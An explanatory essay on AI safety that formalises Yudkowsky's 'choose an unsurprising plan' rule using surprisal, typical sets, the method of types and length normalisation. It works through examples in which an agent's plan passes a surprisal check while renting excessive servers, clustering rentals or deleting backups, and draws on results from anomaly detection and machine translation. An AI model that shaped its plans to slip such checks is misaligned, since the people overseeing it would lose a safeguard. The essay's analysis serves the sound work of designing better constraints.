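# Typical surprisal and typical features: what a typicality constraint on AI plans must cover

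## The rule of choosing an unsurprising plan, and the terms it uses

A typicality constraint limits which plans an AI system may propose. It uses a probability distribution over plans, and accepts a plan only if certain measurements of that plan fall in the range typical under that distribution. People who work on AI safety are interested in such constraints because a hard search for the highest-scoring plan tends to return an odd one. That plan may score well for a reason the designers didn't foresee, and it may do damage that nobody thought to count. People usually have some experience of how ordinary plans turn out.

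The simplest thing to measure is how improbable the plan itself is. That single number can be ordinary even when the plan's length, resource use or side effects are extreme, so a designer has to work out what else the constraint must cover.

### The rule and its stated reason

*Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a work of fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a compact version of the rule. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, and "corrigibility" is the field's word for the properties that keep an imperfectly built AI from resisting correction. The work lists design principles for an AI that has one bounded job and must not wreck the world in doing it. Under the heading "Conservatism", it says the AI should use an ordinary banana rather than a genetically engineered superbanana wherever the ordinary one will solve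 the problem. More generally, in any search for a solution, at every level of its thinking, the AI should "choose an unsurprising one relative to your probability distribution". But it should not choose the least surprising one, because "anything at a weird extreme of low surprisingness may be ...". This applies especially to strange tasks, which ought to have solutions that are at least a little strange.

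The list dates from June 2022. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky (2022) described it as an afternoon's writing for an online novel and challenged readers to do better before it came out. The novel is *Project Lawful*, also known as *Planecrash*, which *Review Planecrash* credits to "lintamande" and "Iarwain", a pen-name of Yudkowsky's. Dath ilan is the story's invented civilisation, whose researchers think it unwise to build a limited AI at all but want the theory ready in case they have to build one quickly. A reader reposted the list on LessWrong in 2023 under the title *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, and commenters supplied the author's name. This history is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact wording. Yudkowsky planned an hour or two of polishing for some 2,200 words, and the rule takes up three sentences,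 with no formula or threshold.

Still, in giving this reason, Yudkowsky has already granted that a check on surprise alone is incomplete. Very low surprise is not itself a fault, so if the least surprising plan is a bad choice, the fault must lie in some other feature, such as its length or what it leaves behind. Such features can therefore go wrong while surprise stays low, and they matter enough to disqualify a plan. They matter for every plan, including one of middling surprise. The argument supports avoiding the extreme, but it doesn't show that a plan away from the extreme is ordinary in those other ways.

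Under "Mild optimization", he describes what is probably the mechanism he has in mind. A search that optimises hard for one quality reaches extreme solutions, in which correlated qualities become extreme too. On this account, minimising surprise is dangerous in the same way as maximising anything else, and stopping short of the minimum removes that particular pressure. But a system that looks for useful plans is already optimising for usefulness, which also shifts whatever correlates with usefulness, even if surprise stays in the middle of its range.

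Yudkowsky never presented the rule as sufficient. The same list has separate entries for bounding the task, stopping at an adequate solution and low impact. A couple of the entries, like the rule, ask for some of a property but not the maximum. Solutions should have reasonably short descriptions, but not the shortest possible. A machine told to minimise its impact might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient died, to limit the cure's wider effects. One reply to *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* said more generally that some principles that guide a human designer well would be "actively dangerous" as targets for the system to optimise while it runs. Unsurprisingness looks like one of those principles. The last entry in Yudkowsky's list even mentions that a machine could indirectly behave in surprising ways while trying to be unsurprising.

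### Surprisal, entropy and the typical set

Making "unsurprising" exact takes a few terms, most of them from information theory. The base distribution, P, is the probability distribution over plans against which a plan counts as ordinary or strange. The surprisal of a plan x, in bits, is

$$s(x) = -\log_2 P(x)$$

A plan with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, a plan with probability one in a thousand has about 10 bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. The probability of a plan with several steps is the product of each step's probability given the steps before it, so the surprisals of the steps add up to the surprisal of the plan.

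One consequence is that even boring plans are wildly improbable. Twenty steps, each with an even chance of being the next one, make a plan with a probability below one in a million. So "unsurprising" cannot mean "probable" in any absolute sense. It has to mean something like "no more surprising than plans from this base usually are", and the natural yardstick is the entropy, which is the average surprisal of plans drawn from the base:

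$$H = \sum_x P(x)\, s(x)$$

A statistic, or feature, is any number computed from a plan or from its predicted effects: the count of steps, the money spent, the files changed. Surprisal is a statistic too. The base distribution over plans fixes a distribution for every statistic f, because the probability that f takes the value v is the total probability of all the plans with that value:

$$P(f = v) = \sum_{x\,:\,f(x)=v} P(x)$$

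This gives "weird in other ways" a workable meaning. A plan is weird in f if its value of f is rare among plans from the base, and this can be true whatever the plan's surprisal.

The typical set contains the plans whose surprisal lies within some tolerance ε of the entropy:

$$T_\varepsilon = \{\,x : H - \varepsilon \le s(x) \le H + \varepsilon\,\}$$

Membership in the typical set is called weak typicality because it restricts only surprisal. Strong typicality also requires each kind of step to occur about as often as the base predicts. More generally, a surprisal band is any pair of lower and upper limits on surprisal. Yudkowsky's rule amounts to a band, with "unsurprising" setting the upper limit and the warning about low surprisingness setting the lower one. He never mentions entropy, so centring the band on entropy is a further decision, and the argument for it depends on a theorem.

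The theorem is the asymptotic equipartition property. Suppose a plan has n steps, each an independent draw from the same distribution, with an entropy of h bits per step. Then, as n grows,

$$-\frac{1}{n}\log_2 P(X_1, \dots, X_n) \;\to\; h$$

in probability. In words: a long random sequence almost certainly has a surprisal per step close to the entropy per step. The proof is the law of large numbers, since the total surprisal is a sum of n independent terms that each average h. It follows that nearly all random draws land in the typical set, for any fixed tolerance per step. The set has roughly $2^{nh}$ members, each with a probability of roughly $2^{-nh}$. Unless the steps are all equally likely, those members are a vanishing fraction of the sequences that could occur.

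Real plans do not consist of independent draws. Shannon, McMillan and Breiman extended the result to stationary ergodic sources, which are processes whose statistics do not change over time and whose long-run averages in a single run match the averages over many runs. Plans do not meet that condition either, since they have beginnings and ends. The property needs only some version of the law of large numbers, so it may hold well enough for a given base, but it is safer to draw a few thousand plans and check how widely their surprisals spread. The theorem also covers only random draws, so it does not apply to a plan that a search has selected for its usefulness.

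### Sixteen tosses of an unfair coin

Suppose a plan is the ordered sequence of results from 16 tosses of a coin that lands heads three times out of four. Each head has a surprisal of 0.415 bits and each tail 2 bits. The entropy is 0.811 bits per toss, or 12.98 bits for all 16 tosses.

The most likely single sequence is all heads, because heads is the more likely result of every toss. That sequence has a probability of 1%, 81 times the probability of any particular sequence with 12 heads and 4 tails. But the most likely number of heads is 12, with a probability of 22.5%, because 1,820 different sequences have 12 heads and only one has 16.

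| Heads | Surprisal of each such sequence (bits) | Number of sequences | Chance of that many heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 6.64 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 14 | 9.81 | 120 | 13.4% |
| 13 | 11.40 | 560 | 20.8% |
| 12 | 12.98 | 1,820 | 22.5% |
| 11 | 14.57 | 4,368 | 18.0% |
| 10 | 16.15 | 8,008 | 11.0% |
| 8 | 19.32 | 12,870 | 2.0% |
| 0 | 32.00 | 1 | about 1 in 4 billion |

All heads is the least surprising plan available, but it is weird because only one run in a hundred has that many heads, as the last column shows. A sequence with 12 heads has a surprisal equal to the entropy. A band from 9.8 to 16.2 bits accepts every sequence with 10 to 14 heads and rejects all heads because its surprisal is too low. The band's false alarm rate is about 14%, the share of genuine runs it rejects.

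The typical set is rough for 16 tosses and becomes sharper as runs get longer. The standard deviation of the total surprisal grows from 2.7 bits for 16 tosses to 27 bits for 1,600, but the deviation per toss falls from 0.17 bits to 0.017. For 1,600 tosses, the entropy is 1,298 bits. The all-heads sequence has a surprisal of 664 bits, about 23 standard deviations lower, so it is far from typical even though it is the single most probable sequence.

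In the coin example, replacing a head with a tail always adds 1.58 bits of surprisal, and the order of the tosses has no effect. Limits on surprisal are therefore also limits on the number of heads. Most features of a plan have no such simple relation to its probability, so the example overstates how well limits on surprisal constrain a plan's features.

### What a constraint has to specify

Turning the rule into a working check requires a base distribution, the statistics to test, limits for each statistic, and a way of choosing among the plans that pass. Yudkowsky's running example, an animated broom ordered to fill a cauldron, can illustrate what each involves.

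The base might be the plans people have made for similar jobs, so that "ordinary" means ordinary for a person. It might be the outputs of a language model, which assigns a probability to each next piece of text and so makes surprisal easy to compute. Or it might cover every possible plan and halve a plan's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description, which makes simple plans the ordinary ones. The same plan can be ordinary under one base and surprising under another. "Keep fetching water for ever" takes very few words to specify, so it is ordinary under a simplicity weighting, but hardly anyone who wanted a full cauldron would plan it.

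A plan's surprisal also depends on whether the base covers all plans or only successful ones. No successful plan can be more probable than success itself, so if one plan in a thousand from the general base fills the cauldron, every plan that fills it has a surprisal of at least about 10 bits. This is one way to make sense of the remark that a weird task should have a slightly weird solution, because the minimum surprisal of a successful plan rises as success becomes rarer. Conditioning the base on success lowers the surprisal of each plan that fills the cauldron by about 10 bits. A designer who sets the limits using the conditioned base but scores candidates against the general base unknowingly makes the upper limit about 10 bits too strict.

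The statistics for the broom might be surprisal alone, or surprisal plus the number of trips to the well, the litres drawn and the area of wet floor. Counting trips requires only the plan, but wet floor is an effect, so measuring it requires a model of the world that predicts it. The reply to *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* that warned about run-time targets also said that plans should not push the world far outside what humans can reason about. This constrains effects, and a broom could violate it with a plan that reads as routine.

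For each statistic, the designer then decides how much of the base's usual range to accept and whether to cut off one end or both. Excluding part of the range causes some false alarms. Setting an upper limit on wet floor is an easy decision. It is harder to decide whether an implausibly dry floor should also count as strange, though the case of the cancer patient suggests that suspiciously small effects are sometimes worth checking.

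The "Conservatism" entry gives no guidance on choosing among accepted plans beyond staying unsurprising. The entry on mild optimization adds that the machine stops looking once it has an adequate solution. Suppose the broom draws plans at random from the base and takes the first one that both passes the limits and fills the cauldron. The result is a random sample from the base, conditional on passing and on success. Quantilizers, which sample from the most useful fraction of the base, also use randomness to limit how strongly the search optimizes, while conservative planning tries to rule out strangeness in features that nobody has listed. A broom that instead ranks every accepted plan and takes the top one optimizes as hard as it can over whatever the limits don't constrain, which includes the amount of water if surprisal is the only statistic with limits.

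## What a check on surprisal lets through

In the unfair-coin example, surprisal determined the number of heads. Under most base distributions, though, a plan's total surprisal can be typical even when its parts are very unusual. Very probable steps may offset improbable ones, or the alarming part of the plan may contribute little surprisal compared with the rest.

### A base under which every plan passes

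If the coin is fair and we toss it 100 times, every sequence has a probability of $2^{-100}$ and a surprisal of exactly 100 bits, so the entropy is also 100 bits. A jumble with 52 heads, a strict alternation of heads and tails, and 100 heads in a row all have a surprisal equal to the entropy. A surprisal band therefore accepts every sequence if it includes 100 bits and rejects every sequence otherwise.

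*Weak Typicality* (Yeung, 2012), a set of lecture slides on information theory, introduces the subject with a fair coin, calling a sequence of tosses "normal", or "typical", if about half are heads. Weak typicality doesn't capture that idea for a fair coin, because every sequence has the same surprisal. A direct limit on the number of heads does. For 100 tosses, accepting only sequences with 40 to 60 heads rules out the all-heads sequence, with a false alarm rate of about 3.5%.

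The check fails completely only if the base is exactly uniform. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, the surprisal of 100 tosses has a standard deviation of only 0.29 bits, and the surprisal of all heads is 2.8 bits below the entropy, or almost ten standard deviations. A band set from that standard deviation would exclude that sequence. But a real plan also contains choices whose surprisal varies by many bits, and this variation hides a difference of 2.8 bits.

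Real base distributions are probably uniform over some choices. If eight suppliers are interchangeable, choosing any one of them adds 3 bits of surprisal, so a plan that sends all its orders to one supplier has the same surprisal as a plan that spreads them around.

### Thirty rentals at the expected surprisal

A base with strong preferences has the same problem. Suppose a software agent's plan has 80 steps, each an independent draw from four kinds:

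| Step | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Expected number in 80 steps | Number in the odd plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a: read a file | 1/2 | 1 | 40 | 50 |
| b: edit a file | 1/4 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| c: run a test | 1/8 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| d: rent a server | 1/8 | 3 | 10 | 30 |

The entropy is 1.75 bits per step, or 140 bits for the plan. The plan's total surprisal has a standard deviation of 7.4 bits, so a band of two standard deviations on either side of the mean runs from about 125 to 155 bits.

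The odd plan in the last column has a surprisal of 50 × 1 + 30 × 3 = 140 bits, the exact centre of the band. It also rents three times as many servers as expected. The Chernoff bound, a standard upper limit on the probability that a count strays far from its mean, puts the chance of 30 or more rentals at no more than

$$2^{-80\,D(3/8\,\|\,1/8)} = 2^{-23.3}$$

or about 1 in 10 million. (The exact figure is about 1 in 86 million.) Here D is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of proportions is from another and is zero only when they match. For a plan with proportions $\hat p$ and a base with probabilities $p$, it is

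$$D(\hat p\,\|\,p) = \sum_k \hat p(k) \log_2 \frac{\hat p(k)}{p(k)}$$

For the bound, the two outcomes are "rental" and "anything else".

The method of types explains how the check misses the excess. The method groups sequences by "type", which is the proportion of each symbol in a sequence. Csiszár (1998), in *The Method of Types*, traces the ingredients back to Boltzmann's statistical physics and credits his own group, with János Körner and Katalin Marton, for turning them into a general tool. The method works because there are far fewer types than sequences. If each step in an 80-step plan is one of four kinds, there are about $10^{48}$ possible sequences but only 91,881 types.

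When the steps are independent, all sequences of one type have the same probability. *Information Theory and Statistics*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas, proves this and gives the formula. In surprisal terms, a plan of n steps has

$$s(x) = n\,[\,H(\hat p) + D(\hat p\,\|\,p)\,]$$

where $H(\hat p)$ is the entropy of the plan's own proportions, a measure of how varied its steps are.

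A plan's average surprisal per step is its own entropy plus its divergence from the base, so a decrease in one can offset an increase in the other. The odd plan uses only two kinds of step, so its entropy is only 0.954 bits per step, 0.796 below the base's. Its divergence from the base is also 0.796 bits per step, which exactly cancels the drop in entropy and leaves its average surprisal equal to the base's entropy. Yeung (2019), in *Refinement of Two Fundamental Tools in Information Theory*, writes the condition for weak typicality in this form, as a limit on the size of $D(\hat p\,\|\,p) + H(\hat p) - H(p)$, which makes the loophole easy to see.

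Checking the divergence alone would have exposed the plan. Another theorem in the Cover and Thomas chapter shows that a random draw has the type $\hat p$ with probability at most $2^{-nD(\hat p\|p)}$, which is less than 1 in $10^{19}$ for these proportions. This bound is much smaller than the Chernoff figure because it accounts for the missing edits and tests as well as the extra rentals.

### Counting steps, then pairs and longer blocks

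Strong typicality tests the proportions directly. The definition in *Information Theory and Statistics* accepts a sequence if, for every symbol k in a finite alphabet of m symbols,

$$\left|\frac{N(k)}{n} - p(k)\right| < \frac{\varepsilon}{m}$$

where N(k) is the number of times k occurs. Yeung (2012), in *Strong Typicality*, instead limits the sum of these gaps over all symbols, and adds that a symbol the base never produces must not occur at all. Shannon introduced weak typicality in 1948. According to Yeung, Wolfowitz was the first to use the strong version, in 1964, and Csiszár and Körner developed it into the method of types in 1981.

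Strong typicality implies weak typicality, because if every symbol appears about as often as expected, the total surprisal is also close to its expected value. The odd plan shows that weak typicality does not imply strong typicality. *Strong Typicality vs Weak Typicality*, another set of Yeung's slides, gives a counterexample with the same construction. It uses three symbols with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and a sequence that has extra copies of the second symbol in place of the third, which never appears.

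For the odd plan, the four gaps add up to 0.75. For random plans, the total averages about 0.14. A limit of 0.3 on the total rejects the odd plan but fewer than one random plan in fifty. The limit must be above zero because only about one random plan in 500 has exactly the expected counts.

A plan with exactly those counts (40 reads, 20 edits, 10 tests and 10 rentals) has a surprisal of 140 bits and gaps that are all zero, so it passes both kinds of test. But if all ten rentals come in a row, the agent commits to ten servers without seeing another test result, and nobody gets a chance to notice after the second or third that something is wrong. Among random plans with ten rentals, about 1 in 23 billion has them all together. Neither surprisal nor step counts depend on the order of the steps when the base draws them independently.

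Counting pairs of neighbouring steps fixes this case. A random plan contains about 1.2 places where one rental directly follows another, and the plan with the run contains nine. Csiszár calls the proportions of such pairs a second-order type and extends the idea to blocks of any length. Blocks of k steps suit a base in which each step depends on the k − 1 before it, so pairs also suit a base in which, for example, an edit tends to follow a read.

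A burst of rentals can still pass a check on pairs of neighbouring steps. Suppose the agent rents a server at every fourth step in the second half of the plan, from step 44 to step 80. No two rentals are neighbours, and a designer can arrange the other steps so that the pair counts look ordinary. Nine of the plan's five-step blocks start and end with a rental, compared with about 1.2 in a random plan. But comparing every block's frequency with its predicted frequency is hopeless at this length, because there are 1,024 kinds of five-step block and an 80-step plan contains only 76 blocks. At least 948 kinds must be absent from any plan, however normal. The pattern shows up only if someone groups all the blocks with a rental at each end, and that person must already have thought to check for evenly spaced rentals.

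The counts also miss any difference the labels leave out, so renting a small machine for an hour and renting a data centre for a year both count as d. A designer can split d into finer kinds, but the more kinds there are, the fewer times each one occurs in a single plan and the less informative its count is. Strong typicality needs a finite alphabet for a related reason. With infinitely many symbols, a sequence can have nearly the right proportions and the wrong surprisal, because very rare symbols can contribute a lot of entropy. Yeung describes a fix, "unified typicality", which limits $D(\hat p\,\|\,p) + |H(\hat p) - H(p)|$. The absolute value stops the two terms from cancelling, and the condition implies both weak and strong typicality. It still depends only on proportions, so it would accept the ten rentals in a row.

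### Ten servers or ten thousand

In the server example, each rental was a separate symbol with a surprisal of 3 bits. But a language model scores a plan written in ordinary language token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and most tokens have little to do with what the plan would cause.

Suppose a plan has 1,000 tokens, the surprisal of each token has a standard deviation of 2 bits, and the tokens are independent. Variances add, so the total surprisal has a standard deviation of 2 × √1,000, or about 63 bits. If "10 servers" is changed to "10,000 servers" and the model assigns the new wording about a thousandth of the probability, the total rises by about 10 bits, or 0.16 standard deviations. A plan that started with average surprisal could contain twelve such changes and still be under a limit of two standard deviations above the average.

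The total surprisal is much larger still. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) measured real texts with a language model and found a mean of 2.56 nats (3.7 bits) per token. At that rate, 1,000 tokens carry about 3,700 bits, and the extra 9,990 servers change the total by less than 0.3%.

Tokens are not independent, but *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) gives a reason why the square-root rule is still usable. It compares each token's surprisal with the entropy of the distribution the model drew it from, given all the text so far. These differences average zero whatever came before, so their variances add much as they would for independent draws. This reasoning covers only the variation around a text's own entropies. Some subjects are harder to predict than others, so totals probably vary by more than 63 bits across a whole base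 of plans, which would make the change to 10,000 servers even harder to see.

*Text vectorization via transformer-based language models and n-gram perplexities* (2023) criticizes perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token in bits, for reducing a whole text to one number. A good text with a single very unlikely token can score the same as a text whose tokens are all equally likely, especially when the texts are long. The unlikely token may also be a harmless typing error. A misspelt name can easily add as much surprisal as three extra zeros, and the total doesn't distinguish them.

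Even the 10-bit estimate is optimistic. If an earlier paragraph explains why the job needs a vast cluster, "10,000" may be the most likely number to come next, and it would then add almost no surprisal. A writer could also offset 10 bits by choosing more predictable words elsewhere in the plan.

The obvious response is to test smaller pieces. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) looks for human edits in machine-written text by comparing each sentence with machine-written sentences of the same length. On the assumptions above, the surprisal of a 20-token sentence has a standard deviation of about 9 bits, so the extra zeros shift it by 1.1 standard deviations. In a five-token phrase, they shift it by 2.2, enough to notice. But a 1,000-token plan has 200 such phrases, and if their surprisals follow a bell curve, around five harmless ones will exceed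 a limit of two standard deviations.

Another response is to give some tokens more weight. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) discusses LongPPL, a version of perplexity that puts more weight on tokens far into a long text to judge how well models use long contexts. A weighting for safety would have to pick out the number of servers, and a designer who can identify that number can limit it directly.

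### When surprisal does catch a danger

An upper limit of $U$ bits on surprisal is guaranteed to reject every dangerous plan if those plans together have a base probability below $2^{-U}$. No plan is more probable than the class it belongs to, so each dangerous plan then has a surprisal above $U$ bits.

This guarantee is very weak for long plans. With the limit of 155 bits from the server example, it applies only to dangers with a total probability below about 1 in $10^{46}$. Plans with 30 or more rentals have a total probability of about $2^{-26}$, or roughly 1 in 70 million, which is far too high for the guarantee to cover them. There are so many such plans that an individual one can be exactly as improbable as an ordinary plan.

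The upper limit works better against plans that are strange throughout. A plan with 80 rentals in 80 steps has a surprisal of 240 bits, more than 13 standard deviations above the entropy. The limit allows at most 37 rentals, since a plan with 38 exceeds 155 bits even if all its other steps are reads. This restriction is real but loose, since the expected number is 10.

The check can also catch one very improbable step in an otherwise random plan. Suppose the base allows a fifth kind of step, with a minute probability, that deletes the backups. The other 79 steps use about 138 bits on average, which leaves 17 bits under the limit, so the check will usually reject the plan if the deletion has a probability below about 1 in 110,000. But if the other 79 steps are all file reads, they use only 79 bits and leave 76, and a deletion with a probability of 1 in $10^{22}$ gets through. The protection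 relies on the rest of the plan being random, and a search that selects plans for other reasons may not keep it random.

There is good evidence that surprisal can identify text from a foreign source. Mudireddy and colleagues tested the open-weight language models GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared each text's average surprisal per token with the average entropy of the model's predictions along it. They calculated the standard deviation as if the tokens were independent. Text that the models had generated stayed within two standard deviations. For Llama, an excerpt from an article in *Harper's Magazine* and a text by ChatGPT o1 Pro were both several standard deviations too surprising. The lower limit also excluded excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*, whose surprisal was several standard deviations too low because the model had memorised them.

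An upper limit of three standard deviations separated Llama's text from the other two sources within about 1,000 tokens. If the danger were a plan inserted by another system with a different style, the check might well detect it. But the *Harper's* article failed the check even though nothing was wrong with it, and some of the very long texts that passed were repetitive or ungrammatical. The theorem holds for text of any quality. The check measured whether the text looked like the model's own output, not whether a plan was safe. Images are harder still, with well-known failures in experiments on out-of-distribution detection.

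### Describing the same plan in other units

A plan's surprisal also depends on how much detail its description includes. If the description also records which of 16 equally likely data centres houses each rented server, the surprisal of each rental rises from 3 bits to 7. The entropy of the whole plan rises from 140 to 180 bits, with a standard deviation of 17. The surprisal of the odd plan, with its 50 reads and 30 rentals, rises to 260 bits, which is 4.7 standard deviations above the entropy. The check that passed this plan now rejects it, even though only the description has changed.

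This is an easy way to make the check somewhat stricter about rentals, but a plan with 22 rentals and 58 reads still fits below the new upper limit. The extra detail can also go to the wrong steps. If the description distinguishes 16 kinds of test result but omits data centres, each test adds more surprisal and the check gives more weight to tests. A designer who takes the level of detail from an existing log format sets these weights by accident.

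For a continuous quantity, changing the measurement scale can change how surprising one value is relative to another. Such a quantity has a density, which is probability per unit, instead of a probability for each exact value. Suppose the base predicts how much money a plan will spend. Switching from dollars to a scale of powers of ten multiplies the ratio of the density at $10,000 to the density at $10 by 1,000, because a step of fixed size on the new scale covers 1,000 times as many dollars at the high end. This shifts the difference in surprisal between the two amounts by about 10 bits, even though the base's predictions are the same.

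Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, assume that the designer knows the true density exactly, so the failures they describe cannot come from errors in the model. Their principle is that relabelling the data without losing information should not change which points count as anomalies. Tests based on density or typicality violate this principle. Under mild conditions, some reversible change of coordinates turns any continuous distribution into a uniform one, in which every point has the same density. Both tests then accept every point, as they did for the fair coin. For distributions in two or more dimensions, another change of coordinates swaps the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

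They also built an example that needs no deliberate trickery. Most pixels in an image are near-black, with colours spread over a thousand units of colour space. White pixels are about a thousand times rarer, but their colours fill only one unit, so white has about the same density as black. A person would pick out the white pixels as odd, but the density and typicality tests flag only one shade of dark grey.

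The coordinate argument doesn't carry over directly to plans made of discrete steps, because renaming the steps one for one doesn't change their probabilities. Merging or splitting categories does change surprisal, as with the data centres. Le Lan and Dinh point out that choices about tokens, word forms and even the language of a text also change it. If a plan can be worded in a thousand equally likely ways, each wording has about 10 bits more surprisal than the plan itself, while a plan with only one natural wording has no such increase.

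The probability of a set of plans doesn't have this problem, though someone has to choose the sets. The chance that a plan rents at least 30 servers, or spends at least $10,000, is the same in any units and any wording, as long as the description still identifies the same plans.

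## Plan length and dividing surprisal by length

The examples so far compared plans with the same number of steps. Plans for a real job differ in length, and every extra step adds to the total surprisal. A designer therefore has to decide whether to limit the total, the average per step, or both. Dividing the total by the number of steps to get this average is called length normalisation.

### Limiting the total, the average, or both

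Suppose ordinary plans for some job have about 100 steps, with an average surprisal of 3 bits per step. The designer allows 10% either way, so the limits are 270 and 330 bits for the total, or 2.7 and 3.3 bits for the average.

| Plan | Total (bits) | Average (bits per step) | Limits on the total | Limits on the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 steps at 3 bits | 300 | 3 | accept | accept |
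| 3,000 steps at 0.1 bits | 300 | 0.1 | accept | reject |
| 3,000 steps at 3 bits | 9,000 | 3 | reject | accept |

A step with a surprisal of 0.1 bits has a probability of 93%. An agent that checks a queue, sends a message and checks the queue again could easily take 3,000 such steps, and the total surprisal of 300 bits would look ordinary. Limits on the average surprisal per step reject that plan because 0.1 bits is too low. But they accept a plan of 3,000 steps at 3 bits each, and would accept one of three million, because the average is the same however many steps there are.

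A plan's length equals its total surprisal divided by its average per step. With both sets of limits in force, length must therefore lie between 270/3.3 and 330/2.7, or about 82 to 122 steps. In effect, the designer has limited length, perhaps without checking how long the base's plans usually are. Suppose the base has a 1% chance of stopping after each step. Its plans then average 100 steps, but only 15% have between 82 and 122, so the two sets of limits together would reject at least 85% of them.

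It is cleaner to separate length from everything else. If a plan x has n steps, its probability is the probability of that length times the probability of the plan among all plans of that length. In surprisal terms,

$$s(x) = -\log_2 P(n) - \log_2 P(x \mid n)$$

The designer can test the plan's length, n, against the lengths that the base produces, and then compare the plan's surprisal only with that of other n-step plans. The asymptotic equipartition property, the usual justification for looking at surprisal per step, also compares sequences of one length at a time, so it doesn't show which lengths are normal.

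### What an average hides

With a 1% chance of stopping after each step, a plan runs past 3,000 steps with probability $0.99^{3000}$, or about 8 in $10^{14}$. That is 43.5 bits of surprisal, which ought to be alarming, but it is only 0.0145 bits per step. Every plan from this base incurs the same 0.0145 bits each time it continues, whether at step 10 or step 10,000, so the average doesn't rise with length.

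Averaging also dilutes a single strange action. One action with a surprisal of 200 bits, in a plan of 3,000 steps, raises the average by about 0.07 bits. Whether a check notices depends on the width of the band, and a band of fixed width is the wrong shape. Suppose the surprisal of each step has a standard deviation of 1 bit and the steps are independent. The total then has a standard deviation of √n bits, and the average has one of 1/√n. A band of 0.2 bits per step on either side of the expected average works out as follows:

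| Steps | Standard deviation of the average (bits) | Deviation allowed in the total (bits) | The same, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.20 | 5 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 20 | 2 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 80 | 4 |
| 3,000 | 0.018 | 600 | 11 |

This band rejects about a third of genuine 25-step plans. At 3,000 steps, it has room for three separate 200-bit actions with a little left over. The band should instead narrow in proportion to one over the square root of the length, which amounts to a fixed limit on

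$$z(x) = \frac{s(x) - nh}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}$$

where h is the expected surprisal per step and σ its standard deviation. Two standard deviations at 3,000 steps is 0.037 bits on the average, or 110 bits on the total, so a plan that is otherwise average fails if it contains the 200-bit action. A plan whose other steps happen to run 90 bits below expectation still passes.

If some jobs are harder to predict than others, the spread of the average surprisal shrinks more slowly than it would under the square-root rule, so measuring the spread on plans of various lengths from the base is safer than relying on the rule.

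A limit on the most surprising step catches a single strange action better than any average does. An action with a surprisal of at least u bits has a probability of at most $2^{-u}$. If the agent picks one of 1,000 possible actions at each step, the chance that a random step is that surprising is at most $1{,}000 \times 2^{-u}$. With a limit of 32 bits per step, fewer than one in 1,000 random 3,000-step plans triggers a false alarm, and a 200-bit action is always rejected. The limit works less well if a step is a written command, because 50 tokens of ordinary text also carry nearly 200 bits.

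### Empty translations

Machine translation researchers ran into these problems years ago. A neural translation model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the source sentence and the translation so far, and one of the options is always a symbol that ends the translation. Nobody can examine every possible translation, so the usual method is beam search, which keeps only the k most probable partial translations at each step, where k is called the beam width.

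*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) used an exact search to find a model's single most probable translation of each sentence. Each added word can only lower a translation's probability, so the search can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than a finished one. The test set was 2,169 English sentences, and the model was trained to translate into German. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, and for nearly all of those longer than 40 tokens. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100, was 30.3 for beam search with a width of 10 and 2.1 for exact search. Beam search did well because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences.

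This is a pure case of Yudkowsky's "weird extreme of low surprisingness". The translation with the least total surprisal has an unusual length. A lower limit on surprisal, set from ordinary translations of similar sentences, would probably reject it.

*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) uses a sentence about British women winning an Olympic rowing medal to show how beam search can return an empty translation. At the first step, the stop symbol ranks only 622nd, so a narrow beam discards it. But the correct translation accumulates surprisal as it gets longer, and by its third step it is less probable than the empty translation. A beam wide enough to keep the empty translation will therefore return it. When Murray and Chiang widened the beam of a Russian–English system from 10 to 1,000, the BLEU score fell from 24.9 to 3.7, the translations shrank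 from 90% to 31% of the proper length, and 37.3% of them were empty.

They compared length normalisation with a constant reward γ for each word. The reward amounts to ranking translations by $s(x) - \gamma n$, their surprisal in excess of γ per word. With the beam of 1,000, normalisation brought the BLEU score back to 25.3 and the reward brought it to 25.7, both with outputs within 2% of the proper length. The reward needed tuning, and the best value ranged from 0.35 to 1.20 across language pairs and beam widths. For Russian–English alone, it fell from 0.72 to 0.56 as the beam widened. If γ only measured a property of the base, it shouldn't depend on beam width, so it partly compensates for the search.

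Stahlberg and Byrne ran exact search on a translation model, with and without length normalisation, for the roughly half of their test set where the computation was feasible. Without normalisation, the BLEU score was 27.2 and the outputs had 74% of the proper length. With it, the score was 36.4 and the length 103%. Plain beam search with a width of 10 still did better, at 37.0. They concluded that normalisation gets the length about right but doesn't fix the underlying fault in the model. Someone writing a typicality constraint therefore can't infer much about a plan's other features from having corrected one.

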